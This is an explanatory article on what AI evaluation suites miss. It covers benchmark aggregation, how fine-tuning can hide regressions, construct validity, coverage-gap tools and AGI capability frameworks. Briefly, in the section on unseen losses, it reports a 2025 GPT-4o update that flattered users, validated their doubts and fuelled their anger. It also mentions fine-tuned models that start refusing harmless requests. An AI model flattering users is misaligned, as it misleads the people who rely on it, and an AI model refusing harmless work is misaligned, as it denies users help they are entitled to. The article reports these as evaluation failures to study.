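# What AI Evaluation Suites Fail to Measure, and How Narrow Fine-Tuning Can Hide Regressions

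## Benchmarks, evaluation suites and fine-tuning

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks whose results are presented together to describe a model's abilities. Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text by calculating with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. People ask the same model to debug code, translate letters and comment on medical results, and no suite covers everything they ask.

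Developers also fine-tune models, which means training an already trained model further, by any method, to change what it does. Fine-tuning can raise the scores a developer tracks while weakening abilities the suite doesn't test. The published scores then improve even though the product gets worse for some users.

Suppose a developer has a model with ten abilities, each at a level of 70 out of 100, and a suite with one benchmark each for mathematics, coding and science. The developer fine-tunes the model to do better on those three. The numbers are imaginary:

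| Ability | In the suite? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding, science (each) | Yes | 70 | 78 |
| Translation | No | 70 | 58 |
| Keeping to instructions through a long conversation | No | 70 | 60 |
| Writing, summarising, giving advice, reading charts, admitting ignorance (each) | No | 70 | 70 |

The suite's average rises from 70 to 78, and the developer releases the new version. Real developers never see the whole table, because they can learn an ability's level only by testing it.

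### Items, scores and suites

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, break an evaluation into three operations: select the items, score the model on each, and aggregate the item scores into one number. In the standard case the tester uses every item, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and takes the mean:

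accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Here N is the number of items and each s is the score on one item. If the imaginary mathematics benchmark has 200 items and the model gets 140 right, its aggregate score is 70%.

Benchmark items take different forms. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a compulsory keyword. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problem reports from software projects, and the model has to repair the code. All three benchmarks mark each item right or wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual measures of summary and translation quality return graded scores instead. Ratings from a second language model acting as judge are also graded.

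Combining benchmarks takes a good deal of judgement. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth 25%. The benchmarks range in size from 40 problems to 3,000 questions. A set of 91 office tasks carries 15% of the total, and a set of 100 tasks on long PDF documents carries 5%. The index is mostly text-based and in English. The firm also tests other languages, images and speech but reports most of that work separately, so the imaginary model's decline in translation would barely change the headline score.

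The index's contents also change quickly. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the benchmark weights for version 4.1. Five of those benchmarks, which together made up 54% of the score, are no longer in the index.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, gives guidance on choosing benchmarks in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they survey the public benchmarks. For each candidate, they should ask whether it is now too easy to separate strong models, whether its items may have appeared in models' training data, and whether it measures the capability it names (its construct validity). The guidance also lists cost and whether other people have already reported results on the benchmark, which probably favour benchmarks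 that are already widely used.

### Who uses the results

Developers use benchmark scores throughout training, including to choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, to keep. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how a team at Amazon did this with an open model of 106 billion weights. During training on coding, the team kept the checkpoint from step 33, where the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming, peaked at 75.9%. During training on reasoning, they tuned the run against GPQA and treated AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, as a "guardrail" on which they would accept a drop within measurement noise. GPQA rose by 5.3 points and the two AIME scores fell by 2.8 and 2.6. Those falls may be noise, because repeat runs of one AIME test on an unchanged checkpoint had differed by 4.6 points.

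In that project, the LiveCodeBench and GPQA scores were target scores, meaning benchmark results that developers train towards or use to choose between versions. An untargeted ability is one the developer did not set out to change.

Developers also consider scores when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests updates to ChatGPT. It first runs them on test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, then has experienced staff try them, runs safety tests, and gives them to a small number of users as a trial.

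Buyers and public authorities usually see the scores later. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards agency NIST invites comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists because they read evaluation reports without running the tests. In Europe, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and to hold outside the test conditions, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST has also begun testing models on data that their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026). A procurement officer who compared the two versions of the imaginary model on its developer's suite would see an eight-point gain but no information about translation.

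### How developers train a model

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of general text, adjusting its weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) notes that this was once the only training models received, as with GPT-3 in 2020. Such models were capable but often failed to follow instructions, so developers added a short second phase to correct them. That phase now uses hundreds of billions of tokens, about as much data as GPT-3's entire training.

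The second phase usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) explains, the training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood of those examples:

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y | x)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is the example answer, θ is the model's weights, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. The sum runs over all the examples. The loss L falls as the example answers become more probable.

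Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form, adjusts the model's weights to favour the better answer. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, DPO takes comparatively little compute because it needs no separate model to score answers and generates no new answers during training.

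In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A program can rate mathematics answers by comparing the final answer with a key, and code by running tests. When no such check exists, developers use a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chang and colleagues used eight stages in sequence, starting with SFT, followed by six rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of work with software tools, and ending with a round using a reward model.

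### Why training for one ability changes others

A language model's abilities all depend on the same weights, so a training stage that changes them to improve coding may also change translation or any other ability. Chang and colleagues thought carefully about the order of their stages, but they write that the order "does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters".

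A little calculus shows what decides the direction of the side effect. Let L_T be the loss on the training examples, and let L_U be the loss the model would have on translation if anyone computed it. A small training step of size η moves the weights against the gradient of L_T, and to a first approximation it changes L_U by

−η (∇L_T · ∇L_U)

If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive and translation improves without being targeted. If they point in opposing directions, translation gets worse, and if they are unrelated, it barely changes. In the imaginary run, two untargeted abilities got worse and the other five did not change. The objective does not include L_U, so the training procedure cannot correct a rise in it.

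Developers can add a term to the training objective to limit drift. In reinforcement learning this is usually a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers to the training prompts diverge from those its starting version would give. The penalty is optional and applies only to the prompts in the run. Chang and colleagues set it to zero for the reasoning stage and most of the coding stage. Developers can also mix some of the original pretraining data into the later run, but *Large Language Models* reports that benchmark regressions persisted in RLHF despite this.

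How much damage fine-tuning does depends heavily on the data. In trials for their final stage, Chang and colleagues found that one set of prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding and following instructions, and that another hurt its scientific reasoning. After they removed defective examples from the first set, the benchmarks they monitored moved by at most 1.3 points over the stage. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025), on a model for recommendation tasks, describes an extra stage after SFT that brought most general benchmarks back to about the original model's level. Side effects can also be hard to classify. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares successive checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, and finds that preference optimisation increased both the number of supported factual claims and the number of refusals. Users would disagree about whether the extra refusals are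 a loss or caution.

### Regression and forgetting

A regression is a loss of ability or reliability from one version of a model to the next. Forgetting is a regression caused by further training, and it includes cases where an ability survives in the weights but has become harder to elicit. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count an item as forgotten when the model answered it correctly before a training stage and incorrectly afterwards, but they caution that such a change does not necessarily mean the knowledge is gone.

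*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting much more broadly, as any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, its default behaviour or its reliability in carrying out instructions. Under this definition, forgetting has occurred if a model starts refusing harmless requests, even if it has lost no factual knowledge. The broader definition is closer to what users complain about, but it requires someone to decide which changes are harmful, and Thede and colleagues accept that some are trade-offs that depend on the application.

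A new model can be worse than an older one at some task without having forgotten anything. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had "screwed up" the writing quality of GPT-5.2, which users were comparing unfavourably with the older GPT-4.5. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his explanation that most of the effort had gone into reasoning, coding and engineering. Users who switched from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.2 lost some writing quality, but Altman described neglect, and GPT-5.2 may never have learned to write as well as GPT-4.5.

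### Two ways a loss stays unseen

In the simpler case, no test covers the ability, as with translation and long conversations in the imaginary suite. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI reports that results on its test sets had generally looked good and that users in the small trial had seemed to like the new version, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the test and trial results.

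In a case closer to the imaginary one, Thede and colleagues fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on a standard test of knowledge and by 0.7% on IFEval, while its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. With only the two standard tests, the model would have looked stable.

Sometimes a test exists but nobody runs it at the right point in training. Chang and colleagues trained a model in eight stages and did not track any single suite through all of them. The model scored 67.8% on SWE-bench Verified after the stage that trained it for software engineering, and 65.6% two stages later, at the end of training. They do not attribute the drop to either of the last two stages.

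Fine-tuning can also hide a loss in an ability that a test does cover, if gains elsewhere offset the loss in the average. Suppose the developer adds a general benchmark of 500 items, 300 in mathematics and 200 in translation. Before fine-tuning, the model gets 210 mathematics items and 140 translation items right. Afterwards it gets 234 and 116 right. The total is 350 both times, a score of 70%, although the translation score has dropped by twelve points. Even a complete suite, with one benchmark for each of the ten abilities, would not reveal the loss if the developer read only the mean, which goes from 70 to 70.2.

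Harmon and colleagues object to this kind of bookkeeping because items of knowledge are not interchangeable. Remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count the two kinds of change separately, and the familiar figure turns out to be the difference between them:

change in accuracy = (items gained − items lost) / N

The net change on the 500-item benchmark is zero, with at least 24 items gained and at least 24 lost. An average is still the right summary for a buyer whose work has the same mix of tasks as the benchmark and who cares only about the total. A translation agency is not such a buyer and would need results for each item, or at least for each subject. Item-level results are not available for many benchmarks, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which tries to put models on a common scale across many tests, had to use average scores.

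## When a test measures the capability it names

A buyer who has a result for every item still needs to know what the items measure. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 with a reported score of 87% on GPQA, under the label "graduate-level reasoning". In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel notes that people might use that score to answer three very different questions: whether the model reasons at graduate level, whether it can write a research paper, and whether it can help with high-school homework. The full GPQA has 448 multiple-choice science questions, written for research on how people can supervise AI systems. Reuel thinks the step from those questions to "graduate-level reasoning" is far too big.

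Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability that people say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described the problem in 1955. As *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explains, it arises with abstract qualities that have no direct measure, unlike length or weight. Some theorists treat validity as a property of the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat it as a property of the conclusion someone draws from the test, and write it as

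M ∧ A → I

Drawing a conclusion from a test score requires assumptions, and broader conclusions require more of them. Inferring from a GPQA score that a model can answer hard multiple-choice science questions takes few assumptions, while inferring that it can write research papers takes many.

### Four kinds of evidence

A test has content validity if its items cover every important part of the capability. GPQA has no questions in law, history or economics, so it lacks content validity as a test of graduate-level reasoning in general.

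Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and compared how they ranked the models. Capability benchmarks in the same group mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Because "bias" may cover several unrelated things, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that those benchmarks are badly made.

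A test has discriminant validity when its score doesn't depend on other abilities. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes items like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlate more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks (by 0.15 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23). Fine-tuning that improves reasoning could therefore raise a model's BBQ score without making it any less biased. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

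Capability benchmarks also have trouble isolating the capability they name. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. One general ability behind all the scores could produce this pattern, and they did not adjust for it. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

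A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance, and ecological validity if they hold in real settings. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in which 1,298 people in the UK were given descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than a control group who mostly used web searches or their own knowledge. The models' scores on matching questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In about half of a sample of 30 conversations, the user's first message left out information the model needed.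 Exam questions supply that information, so they can't detect this failure. Newer models may be better at questioning users, but a MedQA score wouldn't show whether they are.

### Consistent and still wrong

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes a detail that shouldn't matter. Reliability limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the rule from psychology:

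r(test, outcome) ≤ √(reliability of the test)

A test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate with an outcome at no more than about 0.63, even if the outcome is measured perfectly. Reliability limits only how high the correlation can be, so a perfectly reliable test can still have no validity.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. The answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the items or changed the punctuation, but much less stable when they reversed the order of the answer options. The questionnaires also correlated with one another as theory predicts, which is evidence of convergent validity. The researchers then gave the models related tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women and recommending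 neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters. The questionnaire scores didn't match the models' behaviour on these tasks. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so a model chosen for its less sexist answers could write more sexist letters.

Automatic grading can fail in the same way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that AI models marking essays gave consistent scores, but each model had its own bias. Averaging repeated scores from one model reduces random variation but doesn't remove that bias.

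### A review of 445 benchmarks

Andrew Bean, who led the medical study, also led *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of how benchmark makers deal with validity. The review started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then removed papers that did not test language models' capabilities, leaving 522. Experts, 29 in all, read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about the phenomenon (the ability the benchmark was meant to measure), the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into fixed categories for counting.

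About 22% of the papers did not define the phenomenon. Of those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, as often happens with words like "harmlessness". Therefore, only about two in five benchmarks had a definition that most experts would accept.

Of the papers, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience samples, items chosen because they were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, the mathematics competition that Amazon's team used as a guardrail. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems have numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle large numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

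These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and everything since 2024.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should:

- define the phenomenon and measure its components separately;
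- keep unrelated demands, such as awkward answer formats, from affecting the score;
- choose items that represent the whole task;
- explain the limits of any data they reuse;
- check whether items have leaked into training data;
- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors models make;
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon.

The advice to measure components separately would also have exposed the imaginary 500-item benchmark, where gains in mathematics cancelled losses in translation.

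Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, as a worked example. They judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school math but want more clarity when people use it as evidence of "logical reasoning". The problems also test reading comprehension, and Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires, as a method called ADeLe does.

### Searching benchmarks for a stated use

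A buyer can't read tens of thousands of items to find out whether a suite covers a particular job. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 suites in about five seconds. The user describes a use in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample test questions for it in different formats. The tool converts these questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the items that match most closely. A language model then discards matches that are clearly off topic.

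Diddee and colleagues looked for missing facets by taking 20 broad capabilities and varying one detail of each. When they searched for items on writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 35% for JavaScript and 10% for Go. A team that works in Go would learn little from these suites' coding scores. This is a coverage gap, meaning a capability that matters to someone but that no benchmark in the suite tests adequately. A language model judged relevance, but a simple keyword search showed the same trends.

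The tool can also show whether rankings hold up. Diddee and colleagues chose uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, ranked eight models on it, and ranked them again on the items the tool retrieved. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Small sets of items give unstable rankings anyway, so they also compared the full benchmark with small random samples of itself and took the difference:

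divergence = τ(benchmark sample, full benchmark) − τ(retrieved items, benchmark sample)

The model rankings barely diverged for some uses but reversed for others. Models near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could come almost last at completing passages about it. Diddee and colleagues trace such reversals to changes in format or scoring, to different ideas of what the skill is (one "puzzle" item involves counting coloured objects, another helping with a crossword), and to the difference between recalling knowledge and applying it.

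The evidence on rankings is weaker than the evidence on missing facets. Ten practitioners checked the tool's results. For the uses in the ranking experiment, their average relevance rating was 0.58 out of 1, while the language model's was 0.88. Diddee and colleagues dropped uses that people rated below 0.5, but a rating of 0.5 means only "partially relevant". Some rankings probably reversed because the retrieved items tested a different skill.

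### A poetry benchmark without haiku

Diddee and colleagues give the example of a "poetry" benchmark that may never test for haiku. Whether that omission makes the benchmark invalid depends on the conclusion drawn from it. No benchmark can include every verse form, and content validity requires a representative sample. If models that write good sonnets and ballads also write good haiku, leaving haiku out does little harm to a claim about poetry in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the term "extrapolation" for the step from one test to related tasks, which requires evidence that performance holds up across them.

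Haiku might well fail that condition, because the form depends on brevity and, in English, usually on counting syllables. A model could lose that skill in fine-tuning and still write longer poems well, and its poetry score wouldn't change. Someone who wants a model to write haiku therefore needs a test that includes haiku, even if the benchmark is a fair test of poetry overall.

### High scores and invented languages

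Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described fictional languages to several models, gave no examples, and asked the models to write in them. One task was to add an irrelevant second verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". Another was to translate sentences using about 15 rules. A harder version of that task had about 17 rules, and its answers were mostly digits and punctuation.

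The main finding is that the models' output moved in the direction the rules required in all three families of tasks. Some translations were perfect, but performance was uneven. On the harder translation, median similarity to the answer key (1 is a match) was 0.65 for Qwen3 with step-by-step thinking on, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. OLMo 2 had scored 87.6% on GSM8K and 85.6% on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark.

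Zimmerman and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that at least some established benchmarks lack construct validity. In their view, much of what people call reasoning requires a model to follow the meaning of an instruction even when familiar patterns of text suggest a different response. If a model can score well on a reasoning benchmark and still do this poorly, the benchmark doesn't establish that it can reason. They cite earlier work in which scores fell after researchers made controlled changes to GSM8K-style problems.

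The new tasks may instead test something else, and some of the study's own results support this. Scores fell steeply when the answers changed from letters to digits and punctuation. In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor of difficulty was whether the output had to be in something other than ordinary English, and the hardest task was also the one whose answers split into the most tokens. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether a model failed to represent a rule or only failed to produce the unfamiliar symbols. A person who reasons well might also make mistakes when writing in an unfamiliar script.

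Low scores on a hard test don't show that an easier one is invalid. Stronger evidence would be the two kinds of test ranking models differently, but here the rankings mostly agree. Qwen3 and GPT-4o beat OLMo 2 and Llama 3 on the translations, and the published results that Zimmerman and colleagues collect show the same split on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and its revised version (with GPT-4 in place of GPT-4o). Five model set-ups are too few to be sure, but the gap in scores looks more like a difference in difficulty and format than proof that the benchmarks are invalid. The gap does count against reading a GSM8K score as a measure of reasoning with any kind of material.

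The models in the study are also well behind current models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest built on linguistic reasoning puzzles, reports that proprietary models have caught up on a task where earlier studies found even the best models weak, while open models still lag far behind.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "reasoning". Researchers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) had almost no consensus on what it means for AI systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a claim about a hidden ability needs a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) approaches the problem with a statistical model of capabilities.

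### Reading a narrow score narrowly

*The Benchmark Trap* takes the severe view that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading without evidence of construct validity. One reply is that a narrow benchmark does no harm if people interpret its score narrowly. GSM8K is a reasonable test of grade-school word problems, but calling it a test of reasoning is misleading.

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn this reply into a procedure. The reader states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They apply it to ImageNet, a photo classification benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. A reader can therefore still conclude that one model classifies photos better than another, but not that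 a model's error rate on ImageNet holds for photos in general.

Even a narrow reading requires test items that are independent of the model, come from the population the reader cares about, and are numerous enough. GSM8K has a problem with independence. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that the original items had leaked into training data.

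Reading the scores carefully also won't reveal changes the suite didn't measure, such as the imaginary model's decline in translation. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a decision based on a score as a further inference with its own conditions. One is that the decision rule reflects how useful the choice is for its purpose. A developer who releases the new version because three scores rose is assuming that nothing important outside the suite got worse, and those scores can't support that assumption.

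## Cognitive abilities that suites test thinly

Diddee and colleagues searched public benchmarks for coverage of the Go programming language and found little. Gaps that nobody has thought to search for are harder to find. To find one, a researcher has to compare the suite with a list of the abilities it should cover, and the most developed lists come from psychology. Two groups have adapted such lists to AI models. A third group works from concepts that a model formed during training, so nobody has to draw up a list in advance.

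### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches the full range of human mental abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide that range into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses, switching approach). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these building blocks. The paper defines the faculties by what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so.

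The Google DeepMind group thinks useful benchmarks already exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but sees large gaps in coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. This is expert judgement, since the paper doesn't count the benchmarks for each faculty. A day after the paper's date, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to design new tests and added executive functions to the list of gaps.

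The framework would help a developer find one of the two hidden losses in the first section's imaginary model. It puts following instructions through a long conversation under sustained attention, so a developer using it would look for a test of that ability. Translation has no category of its own. It depends on understanding text, producing text and knowing languages, which the framework puts under perception, generation and memory. A twelve-point fall in translation might barely change any of those three scores.

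The framework also leaves out propensities, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The sycophancy that OpenAI missed in April 2025 was mostly a propensity, since GPT-4o could presumably still disagree with people. Burnell and colleagues say that propensities need their own tests, and that anyone deploying a system for a particular job must still test it on that job.

Their protocol for measuring the ten faculties has three stages:

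1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one ability, stay private, vary in difficulty and format, and pass an outside audit.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The resulting profile places a system on a human scale for each of ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system above the human median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings, while one below the median on any of them would probably struggle in some. They say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to practical work. The profiles in their paper are of invented systems.

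A percentile scale that compares a model with people is easy to interpret, but it can miss regressions at the top. If the best person in the sample gets 80% of a reasoning test right, a model that drops from 98% to 85% still outperforms everyone, so its percentile doesn't change. A developer comparing two versions would need the raw scores too.

### What tests of the five could look like

The gaps are easier to picture with some examples of what might fill them:

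| Faculty | A possible test | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Let the model practise an invented procedure with feedback, and compare early attempts with late ones | The procedure resembles one in the training data |
| Metacognition | Ask for answers and for the chance that each is right, and compare those chances with the results | The model gives the same confidence every time and happens to be right about that often |
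| Attention | Add irrelevant facts to a problem and see how far accuracy falls | The added facts change what the problem means |
| Executive functions | Change a sorting rule without warning and count how long the model keeps to the old one | The model recognises a well-known psychology experiment |
| Social cognition | Describe an awkward remark and ask how the listener will take it | The model remembers a similar story |

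In several of these tests, the useful result is the difference between two conditions. For example, a model that gets 90% of plain math problems right and 60% of cluttered ones loses 30 percentage points to distraction, while a model that gets 65% and 62% loses only three, although it is much worse at the plain problems. An ordinary accuracy score would not separate attention from mathematical ability.

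The boundaries between faculties are partly a matter of choice. Burnell and colleagues note that psychologists often class control of attention as an executive function. Learning and memory are also hard to separate, because a model that can't answer a question about yesterday's lesson may never have learned it or may have forgotten it. Tools can change which ability a test measures. If a model can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues require, at a minimum, that people in the comparison get the same tools.

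The contest offered $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16 to build evaluations on Kaggle, a competition platform, and try them on leading models. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), one entrant's account, describes an "Optimizer Benchmark" for the executive functions track. Entries like this add candidate tasks, but most probably still lack the human comparison that the protocol requires, because a month is very little time to recruit a representative sample of adults.

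### Ten components and one score

Burnell and colleagues leave the ten results separate. An earlier project adds ten results together. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities, and adapt tests that psychologists give to people. Each of ten components contributes up to ten percentage points:

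AGI score = c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀, with each c between 0 and 10

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 did better on seven components and the same on three, including long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call the pattern "jagged" because the models were strong in areas that depend on knowledge but very weak in some basic cognitive abilities. Both models are now well behind the leading ones, so the zero for memory storage may not apply to newer systems.

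The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but the psychological theory doesn't require them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which wasn't developed to judge AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. It recommends that researchers disclose those decisions as choices.

GPT-5's overall score depends on how the components are weighted. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine components shared the rest equally, the score would fall from 57% to 51%. If memory storage didn't count, the score would rise to 63%. GPT-5 would still rank above GPT-4 under any positive weights, because it did at least as well on every component and better on most. Weights can change the order of two models only if each beats the other on some component, as when fine-tuning improves some of a model's abilities and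 damages others, and the fine-tuned version is compared with the original.

Adding the component scores together is a bigger problem than how they are weighted. A model with full marks on nine components and zero on memory storage would score 90%, even though, unlike a well-educated adult, it couldn't retain anything new. Taking the geometric mean of the ten scores would be stricter, but it gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, which hides a good deal of progress. The ten separate scores avoid both problems and are more useful for finding gaps.

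Tests adapted from human ones may also lack construct validity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that validating a test on people can't establish that the adapted items measure the same property in a machine, or that a score means the same thing for two differently built systems, whose memory, tools and prompts may also differ. Burnell and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues' work as an example of efforts that don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The criticism is fair, but Hendrycks and colleagues did publish scores for real models.

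Both maps are based on the assumption that categories devised for people are useful for AI. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties won't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities with no human counterpart. Other researchers categorize abilities differently. For example, ADeLe, the method for rating what each item demands, uses 18 dimensions. Each set of categories makes some gaps easier to see than others.

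### Concepts that no question touches

Researchers can avoid choosing the categories themselves by taking them from a model. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, most of which are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns in a very large dictionary. Automated tools then label each pattern in words, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". Bohacek and colleagues call these patterns concepts, and their dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, has more than 45,000 of them.

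To measure how well a benchmark covers a concept, they run its items through the model. For each item they average the concept's activation (how strongly the pattern is present) over all the tokens, so that long items don't dominate. They add up these averages across the benchmark to get a total, A, and compare it with the totals for the other concepts:

coverage of concept c = A(c) / (mean of A over all concepts)

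Suppose a dictionary has four concepts with totals of 6, 2, 0 and 0. Dividing each total by the mean, 2, gives coverage of 3, 1, 0 and 0. A value of 1 means average coverage for that benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues then average each concept's coverage over the whole suite, counting zero for any benchmark where it doesn't appear.

The main suite had ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias, including GSM8K and BBQ. It covered a few concepts heavily and most only lightly. The ten best-covered concepts included discussions of English Premier League football and a marker for the start of a new conversation. Concepts about the AI itself, such as its instructions and the limits of role-play, were among the least covered. The analysis labelled 314 concepts, about 1%, as missing from the suite, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements"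 and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information".

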